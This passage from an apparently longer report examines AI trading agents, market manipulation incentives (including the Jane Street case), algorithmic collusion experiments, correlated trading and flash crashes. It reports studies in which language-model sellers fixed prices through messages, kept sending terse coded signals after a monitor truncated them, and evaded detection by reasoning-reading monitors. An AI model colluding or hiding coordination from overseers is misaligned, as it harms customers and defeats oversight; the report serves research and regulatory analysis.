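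The firm also says two earlier reviews cleared it. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* describes one by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's surveillance department a month later, which reportedly found no evidence that the firm had moved the index to benefit its options. The reviews covered 16 and 17 months of the 27-month period in SEBI's order. SEBI says it saw abnormal volatility on expiry days in December 2024 and set up a team to look more closely. The exchange warned Jane Street in February 2025 on SEBI's instructions, and SEBI says the firm continued to take very large positions in May.

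SEBI barred the firm from the Indian market and demanded ₹4,843 crore in alleged unlawful gains. Fortune (2025) puts this at $570 million, compared with $4.3 billion the firm earned from trading in India in just over two years. SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) announced that most of the restrictions would end once the firm had placed the money in escrow, though the order to refrain from manipulation remained.

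The tribunal has not yet decided whether Jane Street manipulated the index. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that the tribunal has reserved its order on a narrower question, whether SEBI must hand over order records and other documents the firm wants for its defense. SEBI's lawyers said the matter was still under investigation and that they did not allege collusion with the firm's trading partners. SEBI first took an interest in the firm because of press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its proprietary strategies for Indian options. People had developed those strategies, and nothing in SEBI's account suggests that a program found the alleged scheme on its own.

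### When one agent bears the loss and another gets the gain

An agent that can trade on both venues can carry out the scheme alone, so collusion matters only if the loss and the gain fall to different agents. Suppose program A trades shares and program B holds the derivative on 500,000 shares. Each time A tries the large purchase, it loses $50,000, so it learns to stop. B would gain $500,000 from that purchase, but it never places the order. If each program learns only from its own profit, neither has an incentive to carry out the scheme.

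A common owner changes this if it rewards both programs for their combined profit. A's purchase then adds $450,000 to the reward that both learn from. A firm may innocently choose a shared reward so that the programs can learn to offset each other's risks. Rewarding each program only for its own trades would remove A's incentive to make the purchase, but the firm would also lose that benefit.

A manipulator could also realistically split trades among companies with the same owner. SEBI treated Jane Street's four companies as one group, and National Herald's *Jane Street manipulated markets through complex trades on expiry days* reports SEBI's allegation that the firm used an Indian company to get around limits on foreign investors. An investigator who looked at only one company's accounts might miss part of a scheme.

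If A and B have separate owners, any side payment from B to A between $50,000 and $500,000 would leave both better off. But trading programs in these experiments can only place orders, so people would have to arrange the payment, which would be explicit collusion and would leave records. Two programs could instead take turns bearing the loss. They would have to discover this pattern by trial and error, at a cost of $50,000 per attempt, and each would need a way to detect whether the other had taken its turn.

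Two programs that hold derivatives on the same stock can profit from each other's purchases without contact or collusion. If A holds a derivative on more than 50,000 shares, it profits from buying 100,000 shares, and B benefits from the price rise without doing anything. If both programs hold derivatives on 500,000 shares and buy at the same time, each paying on average half the total price rise above the starting price, each maximizes its own profit by buying about 333,000 shares and earns $2.2 million. A common owner could have each program buy 500,000 shares and earn $2.5 million, so the two programs earn almost 90% of that profit without cooperating.

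However, every derivative has a counterparty. If the counterparty is an equally large trader that can also trade the shares, it has just as much incentive to push the price down, and in this model the two efforts cancel out. Shared exposure is most dangerous when the counterparties are many small traders who can't push back, as in India's options market.

A common owner is therefore the most plausible route. Shared exposure is the next most plausible, and it could arise by accident if separate firms' models favor the same position. Side payments between independent programs are the least plausible.

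### What learning agents have done in experiments

The best experimental evidence comes from simulations of a single manipulator. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman) simulates a market whose trades determine a benchmark. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) describes a later version in which the manipulator can use a strategy learned through deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator holds a position outside the market that depends on the benchmark. Many background traders follow simple rules and have no stake in the benchmark.

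The manipulator gained less from its trades in the market than it would have without manipulating, but its outside position more than made up the difference. The combined gains of everyone trading in the market rose when that position was counted but fell when it was excluded, so the manipulator's extra profit did not come from better trading. Under natural assumptions, it came from people outside the market who had bet the other way on the benchmark.

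This result supports the incentive calculation, because an agent rewarded for total profit learned to lose money in one place to earn more in another. But the researchers gave the agent an outside position that made manipulation worthwhile, and the background traders never learned to respond to it. The market had only one learning agent, so the experiment did not test whether separate agents would divide the manipulation between them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey of the risks from interacting AI systems, still uses this study as its main example of learned benchmark manipulation.

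*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) tested a learning agent in a single market with nonlinear price impact, where the agent could not profit simply by betting on the direction of the price. The paper compared the agent with a trader that knew the correct form of the impact formula but had to estimate its parameters from limited data, and concluded that learning algorithms can exploit nonlinear impact. If buying and selling can be profitable without a derivative, any gain on a derivative from the price move is extra profit, and the threshold of Q/2 no longer applies.

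In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), a learning agent profited from the predictable herding of small investors, again in one market. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) had several kinds of learning trader in one market, but it modeled manipulative behavior by rewarding agents for following momentum and trading frequently. Because those rewards directly encouraged the behavior, the results provide little evidence about whether profit alone would lead an agent to manipulate. The agents in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* were selling the same asset and had no second position that could benefit from a false price.

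No known experiment published in 2025 or 2026 has tested whether separate learning agents would manipulate one venue to profit on another. This step has the least direct evidence of any in the feared chain from collusion to crash. A useful test would need at least two linked markets with active arbitrageurs, and would compare agents that learn from their own profits with agents that share a reward. It should also let the agents choose their derivative positions, because the existing benchmark experiment shows what an agent does when it has a motive to manipulate, but not whether it would learn to take positions that create that motive.

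## Trading agents built on language models

A trading agent built on a language model can trade without first practicing in the market. Its training text covers spreads, price wars and cartels, and its instructions can be a page of plain English. It can also write to other agents, which a Q-learning program cannot do.

### How they differ from Q-learning programs

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a language model as a model running in a loop. The model plans a step, other software turns its text into an action such as an order, and the model reads the result and plans again. In the trading experiments by Tran and Yu, each agent received a plain description of the market, the goal of maximizing its total profit, the results of the last 30 periods and a note it had written to itself. The prompt didn't mention competition,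 collusion or punishment.

One practical objection to the Q-learning experiments is that their programs needed millions of periods to settle. The language-model experiments in this section avoid this objection because they ran for a few hundred periods at most. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) points out that a language model also performs reasonably from the first period, which makes it easier for a firm to adopt. But the model has not been through millions of rounds in which cheating led to losses, so if it does not cheat, the reason must lie in its general training, its prompt or the short history it has read.

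Language-model agents could coordinate through open messages, if they have a channel for them, or by watching each other's prices and orders, as Q-learning programs do. They could also send hidden signals, which are messages that look innocent to human or automated monitors but carry a second meaning for the other agents.

### The first pricing experiment

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer started this line of research in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They took the product-pricing market from Calvano's experiment and replaced the Q-learning programs with agents running on GPT-4. Each agent saw past prices and profits, and kept written plans to reread in the next period. They asked the agents to maximize long-run profit and said nothing about collusion. Over 300 periods, prices settled well above the competitive level. Two prompts that differed only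 in a few harmless-looking phrases led to noticeably different prices, both above the competitive level.

The researchers also looked for punishment. They found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and that the agents wrote about avoiding price wars in their plans. Tran and Yu object that a seller who cares only about today's profit will also partly follow a rival's price. When they gave a more recent model, gpt-oss-20b, only the current period's profit as its goal, it had no reason to punish anyone, but its prices followed its rival's in the same way.

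### When the prompt forbids collusion

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports similar experiments with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The competitive price was again about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The researchers started each run with prices within five cents of the competitive level to see whether the agents would keep them there. They also ran some of the prompts on GPT-5.4, a much more capable model.

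| Model | Instruction | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (small) | Maximize profit | 1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small) | Maximize profit, avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximize profit | 1.55 | 0.20 ± 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximize profit, avoid collusion | 1.47 | 0.00 ± 0.04 |

When the prompt didn't mention collusion, the small model's agents earned about 23% more than competing sellers would. The paper argues that their collusion persists even when the prompt forbids it, but the second row only weakly supports this. The margin of error includes zero. By the paper's formulas, two sellers who both charged 1.90 would have an index of almost 1, so an index of 0.19 means that the agents' prices were badly mismatched or often far too high. The paper also says that the instruction made the agents less rational, which hurt both sellers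 and customers. This looks more like a weak model's failure to follow a complicated prompt than collusion.

GPT-5.4 priced competitively when told to avoid collusion. This is encouraging for newer models, but the instruction helps only if firms include it, and firms that earn more from high prices have little reason to do so.

Adding a third seller to a market of the small model's agents also cut the index, from 0.44 to 0.15. Random changes in demand of up to 50% did not reduce the index, although random noise breaks price-trigger strategies among informed traders. The pricing agents could see each other's prices directly, so noise in demand did not hide an undercut.

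The researchers then tested whether the agents' written reasoning would reveal collusion. They adjusted the small model's internal calculations while it was reasoning, which moved the index anywhere from 0.01 to 0.78. None of the seven language models that read the reasoning could pick out the more collusive agents. The paper concludes that regulators should certify agents based on their behavior rather than their explanations.

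This is a fair warning about relying on written reasoning, but the test was unusual because the researchers changed the behavior from outside, so there was no particular reason for the text to change with it. When they instead prompted the agents to collude, a language model's average suspicion score for the reasoning rose from 3.4 to 6.4 out of 10, so written reasoning may still expose a firm that asks for collusion.

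### Sellers who can send messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied a market closer to an exchange. In a continuous double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, as in an order book. Five buyers and five sellers, all GPT-4.1 agents, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. When a bid was at least as high as an ask, the two agents traded at the midpoint of their prices.

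In the basic version, each seller could message all the other sellers once per round. The prompt did not suggest using messages to fix prices, but the sellers discussed prices anyway. Over time their asking prices became more similar, and were above $90 on average. Without messages, their asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds.

The researchers then tried two kinds of pressure. In the oversight version, the prompt warned sellers that they would lose their license if they colluded, and another language model read their messages. If it found strong evidence of collusion, it cut each later message to five characters. In the urgency version, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission any seller that did not keep its margins healthy.

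| Version | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots traded, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | about 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | about 58 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | about 28 |

The last column is a rough estimate of the number of lots sold, found by dividing total profit by average profit per lot. It suggests that the sellers were bad at running a cartel. With messages, they got about $3 more per lot but sold about half as many, and their average profit fell. The buyers also did worse, mostly because so many trades never happened. Profits varied so much between sessions that the fall in the sellers' profit could be due to chance.

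Oversight lowered prices, but the sellers kept trying to coordinate. After the limit took effect, some sent single characters such as a downward arrow, which the others could read as a proposal to cut prices. With urgency added, oversight made almost no difference to the price. However, the chief executive's message also said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades. A seller could improve that score by refusing every low bid, whatever the other sellers did. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that reluctance to cut prices could explain the result without collusion.

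In a separate comparison, sellers using GPT-4.1 got an average of $91.44, while those using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got $88.63 because they were more willing to compromise with buyers. A mixed group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers got $89.37 and had the highest total profit, though the margins of error overlap. Mixing models is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

The benchmark of $90 is also questionable. The researchers treat it as the competitive price because it is halfway between $80 and $100. But at any price in that range, all five sellers want to sell and all five buyers want to buy, so supply equals demand at $81 and at $99 as well. A price of $96 shows that the sellers got most of the gains from trade, but not that they limited competition to get them. The messages are better evidence, because the sellers proposed prices to each other in plain language.

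### Slow bargaining can look like collusion

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, used a market with a clear competitive price. Their 11 buyers and 11 sellers each had a different limit, from $0.75 to $3.25, so that supply equaled demand only at $2.00, with six trades per round. The economist Vernon Smith ran this experiment with people in 1962. The agents had no message channel, knew only their own limits and traded for five rounds. The last round went as follows:

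| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 16% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 12% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28% | 72% |
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |

None of the models converged on the competitive price as people had, and by this measure they did worse than the random bidders in Gode and Sunder's experiment. The agents usually improved on the best offer by a single cent. Those running on GPT-5.4 mostly did not trade until the gap between bids and offers had almost closed, and many rounds ended before that happened.

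Agrawal and colleagues suggest that sellers may signal a wish to cooperate by lowering their offers one cent at a time in a stalled market. Struski and colleagues found the same habit among both buyers and sellers, and prices ended up below the competitive level with one model and above it with the other two. If language models bargain this way even when they aren't colluding, a high price and tiny price cuts are weak evidence of a cartel. This objection applies less to the comparison between sellers with and without messages, because both groups should have the same bargaining habits.

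### Do they punish cheating?

Tran and Yu also ran their forced-deviation test on 13 language models. In the Kyle market, none of the models responded to cheating unless the researchers had told them to. They also earned no more than competing traders would, so they had no cartel profit to protect.

Some of the models still looked like a cartel. An informed trader should trade more when there is more noise trading, because it can hide larger orders. Models that didn't reason before answering barely adjusted their orders. As a result, two traders running on the small model Qwen3-8B traded far too aggressively in a thin market (an index of −5.1) and more cautiously than a cartel in a deep one (an index of 1.4), even though their behavior had hardly changed. GPT-5.5, the most capable model in the trading test, traded almost exactly the competitive amount in both markets.

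In the product-pricing market, one of nine agents, GPT-5.2, clearly punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have matched a little over a third of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, but other agents also mentioned them and did not retaliate when a rival cut its price.

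Traders still didn't punish each other for deviating when they could communicate. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send one message per period, around 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded when another deviated. An unenforced proposal can still do harm if others follow it, as the sellers in the metal market partly did, but any trader can profit by ignoring it.

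Further training can change this. The researchers trained a very small model against a scripted rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of the trained model then kept prices high, though they had not been trained to collude, and either copy lost money if it cut its price by 10%. Competing firms that use the same trained model could conceivably see a similar result, but the effect was fragile, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

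### Real money and real counterparties

Language models have traded real money in public contests, but these contests provide little evidence about collusion. In the best-known one, Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in October 2025 to trade crypto derivatives on the exchange Hyperliquid. After about two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up by around 22% and DeepSeek's model had made a small profit. The other four had lost money, and GPT-5 had lost more than half its stake. Two weeks of trading with borrowed money is too short to separate skill from luck. The accounts were also far too small to move the price of bitcoin, and the agents could not message each other. The contest shows that a language model can run a trading account without a person approving each order.

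Experiments with simulated counterparties leave out much of what would limit a cartel in a real market. The pricing experiments use a formula to simulate customers, and the buyers in the metal market could not buy elsewhere. On a real exchange, a buyer facing five sellers who won't lower their prices can wait, use another venue or attract a sixth seller. A human trader or a fixed-rule program might also learn to exploit agents that hold back from competing.

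The results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced the best-known examples of collusion, are several generations old. Newer models behave differently from one another, with GPT-5.5 trading competitively and GPT-5.2 punishing price cuts. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt, so even a result for a current model may not hold for firms that word their instructions differently. Agents that share a model can also make the same trade without colluding, as in the European Central Bank's experiment on withdrawals from an investment fund.

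## Correlated trading without collusion

Trading agents can all sell at once without colluding or manipulating the market if they respond to the same event in the same way. This is called correlated trading.

If many agents read the same news feed and learned from the same price history, a false headline or a gap in that history will mislead all of them. Agents that run on the same base model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to their own uses, may also misread a true headline in the same way. Similar objectives can also lead agents to make the same trades. Agents rewarded for monthly profit will tend to sell an asset that looks bad this month, even if it is likely to recover within the year.

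Agents that follow the same risk limits can place identical orders even when their forecasts disagree. Suppose 100 agents each hold 1,000 shares, the most their shared risk rule allows, and the rule halves that maximum whenever volatility doubles. If volatility doubles, each agent must sell 500 shares, even if it forecasts a rise. Together they sell 50,000 shares, which may raise volatility again.

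### How it differs from collusion

Traders who collude through punishment restrain their trading to avoid being punished, whereas each agent in a correlated sale places the order that looks best for itself. Over-pruning is somewhere between the two because the programs make the same mistake independently but profit from it collectively.

Correlated sellers usually lose money. With the impact coefficient from the start of this report, a thousandth of a cent per share, one agent that sells 1,000 shares lowers the price by a cent and gets about half a cent less per share than the starting price. If 100 agents each sell 1,000 shares at once, the price falls by a dollar and they get 50 cents less per share on average. If the price then recovers, whoever bought from them makes the profit.

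Correlated trading also needs a different remedy from collusion. More competitors make collusion harder, but they don't prevent correlated trading if all of them use the same data and models, and a competition authority would find no cartel to break up. It helps more if traders differ from one another, or if some have enough capital to buy when others sell.

### How correlated orders add up

The correlation ρ (rho) between two traders' orders is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. For n traders whose orders have the same variance, and where every pair has the same correlation,

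variance of total = n × variance of one order × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The standard deviation of the total order, which is the square root of its variance, measures the order's typical size. The table gives it for 100 traders whose individual orders each have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares.

| Correlation ρ | Typical total order | Typical price move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 shares | $0.10 |
| 0.01 | 14,000 shares | $0.14 |
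| 0.1 | 33,000 shares | $0.33 |
| 0.5 | 71,000 shares | $0.71 |
| 1 | 100,000 shares | $1.00 |

With no correlation, most purchases and sales cancel out, and the total is 10 times as large as one trader's order. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about 71 times as large. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice between two traders, makes the total more than three times as large as it is with no correlation.

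Splitting the same money among 1,000 smaller traders reduces the typical total from 10,000 shares to about 3,200 if their orders are unrelated. If the correlation between their orders is 0.5, the total stays at about 71,000.

The correlation can also rise suddenly. The volatility rule in the earlier example has little effect on a quiet day, but it makes every agent sell when volatility jumps. The average correlation over a calm year would therefore understate the danger.

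Correlated trading isn't always harmful. If bad news makes a company worth less, its shares should fall, and agents that all sell on the news move the price to the right level sooner. Correlated trading does harm when agents make the same error or sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

### Thirty investors in one fund

Anand and colleagues tested whether AI investors would abandon a sound investment together. In their experiment, 50 investors each own one share of a mutual fund. Twenty of them never sell. The other 30 choose at the same time whether to redeem, which means taking $1 now, or to stay until the fund's investments mature. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so it must sell $1.25 of them to pay out each dollar. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives on average

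2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ (theta), between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments.

Suppose θ is 0.7. An investor who stays gets $1.40 if nobody redeems, but only about 92 cents if the 29 others do. The investor therefore does better by staying if the others stay and leaving if they leave, as in a bank run. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, staying is always better.

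Anand and colleagues first gave the decision to Q-learning programs, which learned over 500,000 rounds. When the fund always paid the amount in the formula, all the programs redeemed if θ was below about 0.56 and stayed if it was higher. An investor who expected each of the others to have a 50% chance of redeeming would do the same.

The researchers then added default risk by having the fund pay more than before with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payment unchanged. An investor who cared only about the average would have behaved as before, but the programs kept redeeming together until θ reached about 0.85. At a θ of 0.8, staying paid $1.60 on average if nobody redeemed and about $1.05 if everyone else did, yet most of the programs redeemed for $1.

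### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose that θ is 0.8 and a program's table correctly lists the value of staying as $1.60. The learning rate is 0.1, so each default, which pays nothing, cuts this value by a tenth. Five defaults in a row reduce it to 94 cents, less than the guaranteed $1 from redeeming. The chance of this in any five rounds is about 1 in 3,000, but the programs encountered each value of θ roughly 20,000 times.

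Once a program's entry for staying falls below a dollar, the program redeems and rarely tries staying again. The error therefore persists, as in over-pruning, but here it loses the programs money. It spreads easily because a default causes losses for everyone who stayed, and each investor who leaves reduces what the rest receive.

Further tests support the explanation. When a default still paid 75 cents and the average payment was unchanged, the programs began staying at a θ about 0.2 lower and no longer redeemed at values where staying was always better. A lower learning rate delayed the rush to redeem, though Anand and colleagues argue that it would not prevent the rush forever. In a version where all the investors could redeem and the fund could run out of cash, the programs redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.95, because a run left those who stayed with nothing.

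However, a "strong" fund with a θ of 0.8 still loses everything one time in five. If the chance of default were 1%, the entry would fall from almost $2 to below $1 only after seven defaults in a row, which would practically never happen. The experiment is therefore better evidence about assets with frequent, severe losses than about ordinary funds.

### One language model, thirty decisions

Anand and colleagues also gave the decision to 30 separate copies of DeepSeek-R1, using the same prompt and a setting meant to minimize randomness. Every copy redeemed when θ was very low and stayed when it was very high. Default risk made almost no difference, because the model compared average payments in its written reasoning.

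The copies disagreed when the right choice depended on what the others did. At a θ of 0.55, staying is the better choice only if at most 13 others redeem. The copies generally calculated this limit correctly but made different assumptions about how many would redeem. Some stayed because they assumed the others would choose the best outcome for the group. Others redeemed because they assumed everyone would play safe, treated each choice as equally likely, or planned for the worst. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between runs that tipped the model from one line of reasoning to another.

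The language-model investors thus avoided needless mass redemptions in strong funds, but a fund manager could not have predicted how many would leave a middling one. Redemptions became more predictable when each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. Every copy then reasoned that investors would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff, and total redemptions came close to the theoretical prediction.

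Fewer copies redeemed when the researchers' prompt described the same choice without mentioning funds or investors. If many firms use similar wording in their prompts, it could push all their agents toward the same choice.

The experiment is good evidence that agents with the same base model don't have to trade identically, but the copies disagreed only when the choice was close. If θ fell from 0.9 to 0.45, all 30 would correctly switch from staying to redeeming. They would presumably all switch too if a misleading report made θ look that low, which would be a shared error.

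### When a price move feeds on itself

Correlation makes the first wave of selling larger, but a crash usually also needs the first wave to cause a second. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, combine the two in an extension of Kyle's model. Their AI traders make forecasts that share a common error. The forecasts affect the market, and firms then retrain their systems on data that include those effects. The strength of the whole loop is

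r = φρβ / λ′

where φ (phi) is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ measures how much of their error they share, β (beta) is the strength of the feedback, and λ′ is an adjusted version of Kyle's impact coefficient. A shock of size 1 causes a further move of r, which causes another of r², and so on:

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the multiplier is 2 and a 2% fall becomes 4%. If r is 0.9, the multiplier is 10 and the same fall becomes 20%. If β is zero, r is zero too, so correlated forecasts make prices more volatile but do not multiply a shock.

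The form of the feedback loop is an assumption. Meng and Chen estimate its strength from 13F filings, in which large American investment managers list their shareholdings every quarter. They put φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and r between 0.15 and 0.35. These values give a multiplier of 1.18 to 1.54, so extreme losses would be 18% to 54% larger. The multipliers of 2 and 10 only illustrate how the formula works.

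Even the lower estimates are uncertain. Meng and Chen infer AI use from the growing similarity of institutions' holdings, which could have other causes, such as the rise of index funds. They estimate the feedback by measuring how slowly prices return to fundamental values, but acknowledge that this does not prove that AI forecasts cause the delay. The three estimates multiply to only about 0.12, so the range for r also depends on λ′ being between about 0.34 and 0.78.

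The claim that risk accelerates as adoption grows also has a problem. In the model, adoption lowers λ′, which makes r grow faster than φ. Meng and Chen describe the lower λ′ as a loss of market depth, but they define λ as the inverse of depth. By that definition, the market gets deeper as more institutions adopt AI.

Meng and Chen also propose a test to distinguish shared AI errors from forced selling by indebted funds. If AI users make the same errors in calm and stressful periods, their returns should be about equally spread out in both. Among institutions classed as AI users, the spread was 8% wider under stress, which is not statistically significant. It was 41% wider among the other institutions. This fits the theory, but they acknowledge that the test is weak because the data are quarterly and cover few crises.

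The rest of their model shows how a market might become trapped into using AI. Managers who fear falling behind their peers adopt it, which puts more pressure on the others, and adoption can jump suddenly. People then lose the skill to judge investments without AI, so giving it up is harder than adopting it was.

### Jonathan Hall's argument

Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, explains why traders might become more alike even if nobody wants them to. Jonathan Hall, a former trader and an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagines a trading program called "Val", which uses a deep neural network to find assets whose prices differ from their fair value. His argument runs as follows:

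1. During a long calm period, Val processes more data than people can and earns more.
2. Investors move their money to programs like Val, and human traders leave the market.
3. Firms settle on the best design, and there is little financial reason to fund a different one.
4. More money chases the same opportunities, so firms borrow more to keep their returns up.
5. Conditions change in a way the programs cannot adjust to, and all of them get into trouble together.

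Hall compares this to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel Prize winners. Other firms hired mathematicians to make similar trades, and LTCM almost collapsed after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. He thinks human limitations help keep markets stable, because people who each understand only part of the situation don't all make the same mistake.

The third step is open to doubt. If many identical programs sell for no good reason, a trader with a different model can buy cheaply and profit when the price recovers, so traders have a financial reason to use different models. But that trader needs enough capital to wait for the recovery. LTCM was betting that prices would return to normal, and it ran short of money before they did.

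Hall's second program, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. He worries that such programs would collude, or learn that instability is profitable and make a shock worse. Val would cause trouble by accident, as one of many similar programs, whereas Flo could do so by pursuing profit.

He presented this as a future risk and based his expectation of greater correlation on intuition. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that in October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, though herding was a possible one. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

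Other officials share the concern. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, saying that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they respond similarly to the same prompts. The Bank is studying such herding with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements. In November 2026, its Financial Policy Committee examined the effects of agents responding to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning that month, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. These officials are warning of possible herding and do not describe any that they have observed.

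### Could AI make traders more diverse?

Hall accepts that AI traders might be as diverse as the people they replace, if they use different data, settings and time horizons. He also thinks new models could increase diversity at first and reduce it later.

There is some evidence that AI traders can behave differently from one another. When Anand and colleagues gave each Q-learning program its own inaccurate estimate of θ, some redeemed and others stayed, even after long training. Models from different companies can also trade very differently. In the Alpha Arena contest, their results were too far apart for them all to have made the same trades. Anand and colleagues also cite a study in which Bhagwat and co-authors had language models play different investors. The more these simulated investors disagreed about news of a company, the more unusual the real trading volume in its shares tended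 to be. A firm could therefore get some variety from a single base model by varying its instructions.

Other evidence suggests that automation makes traders more alike. Meng and Chen cite work by Borch and by Khandani and Lo, which found that algorithmic strategies are more correlated than those of human traders. They also cite a study by Bradshaw and co-authors, which found that AI-generated financial analysis reduces the diversity of information.

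In August 2007, many funds that chose shares by quantitative rules lost heavily within a few days, while the market as a whole moved much less. Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, which hurt others that held similar positions. People had designed the funds' strategies, and they could arrive at similar portfolios without any agreement because they relied on similar research and data.

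The correlation between trading agents today is harder to estimate. Meng and Chen's figure of 0.60 comes from the returns of whole institutions and isn't quite the same quantity as the ρ in the table above. By their formula, if the shared and individual parts of the error are equally variable, the correlation between two traders' errors is 0.60 squared, or 0.36. If orders followed those errors, the total from 100 traders would still be about 61 times one trader's order.

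Researchers could measure correlated trading more directly by giving models from different companies the same market history and comparing the orders they place. The history would have to include periods of stress, because models that place different orders on ordinary days may all sell in a crisis. The comparison should also apply the risk limits that firms use, since these could force models with different forecasts to make the same sale.

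Regulators would also need to know which models firms rely on. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully completed a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey, published in October 2026, had deployed AI agents. The figure is not specific to trading, and most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. But people who follow advice from the same model can also end up making the same trade. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on the types of AI that firms use and how the systems were trained.

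## Flash crashes and the evidence on algorithmic trading

When many programs sell at once, how far the price falls depends on how many buy orders are waiting and how fast traders cancel them. In a flash crash, the falling price makes some programs sell and others cancel their buy orders, so each further sale moves the price more.

### How selling drives buyers away

Market makers try to hold an asset only briefly, and they limit how much of it they will hold. A program that has bought too much lowers its bids to discourage sellers, and near its limit it starts selling too. It also has to estimate the asset's value, which is harder when the price moves fast, so it widens its spread in case sellers have better information.

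Some market makers stop quoting altogether. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a study by the Bank for International Settlements and several central banks, gives the usual reasons. A program may have reached a limit on its losses, or its price data may look wrong or out of date. Some programs take prices from a second venue and struggle to quote when that venue stops trading. Others rely indirectly on their rivals' quotes, so when one firm stops quoting, others may stop too.

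Meanwhile, the falling price triggers more selling. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Brokers sell the holdings of clients whose losses have used up their collateral. Dealers who have sold options may also have to sell the underlying asset as its price falls, to keep their positions balanced.

A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Buy orders for 1,000 shares are waiting at each cent below the current price, and someone sells 10,000 shares. In each later round, other programs sell 400 shares for every cent the price fell in the round before, and market makers halve their buy orders.

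| Round | Shares sold | Buy orders at each cent | Price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 cents |
| 2 | 4,000 | 500 | 8 cents |
| 3 | 3,200 | 250 | 13 cents |
| 4 | 5,120 | 125 | 41 cents |

The price falls by 72 cents in four rounds. If the market makers had left their orders in place, each fall would have been 40% of the one before, and the total would have been about 17 cents. The programs that sell in rounds 2 to 4 sell 23% more shares than the original seller but move the price six times as far.

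In Meng and Chen's model of AI traders, the feedback had a constant strength, r, but here its strength doubles every round. The strength is the 400 shares sold for each cent the price falls, divided by the number of buy orders at each cent. It rises from 0.4 at the start to 3.2 in round 4. Once it is above 1, each fall is larger than the one before.

The loop ends when the triggered sellers finish selling or when buyers with spare capital arrive. Most markets have such buyers, but they may need minutes to check for bad news, and a flash crash can be over by then.

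### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

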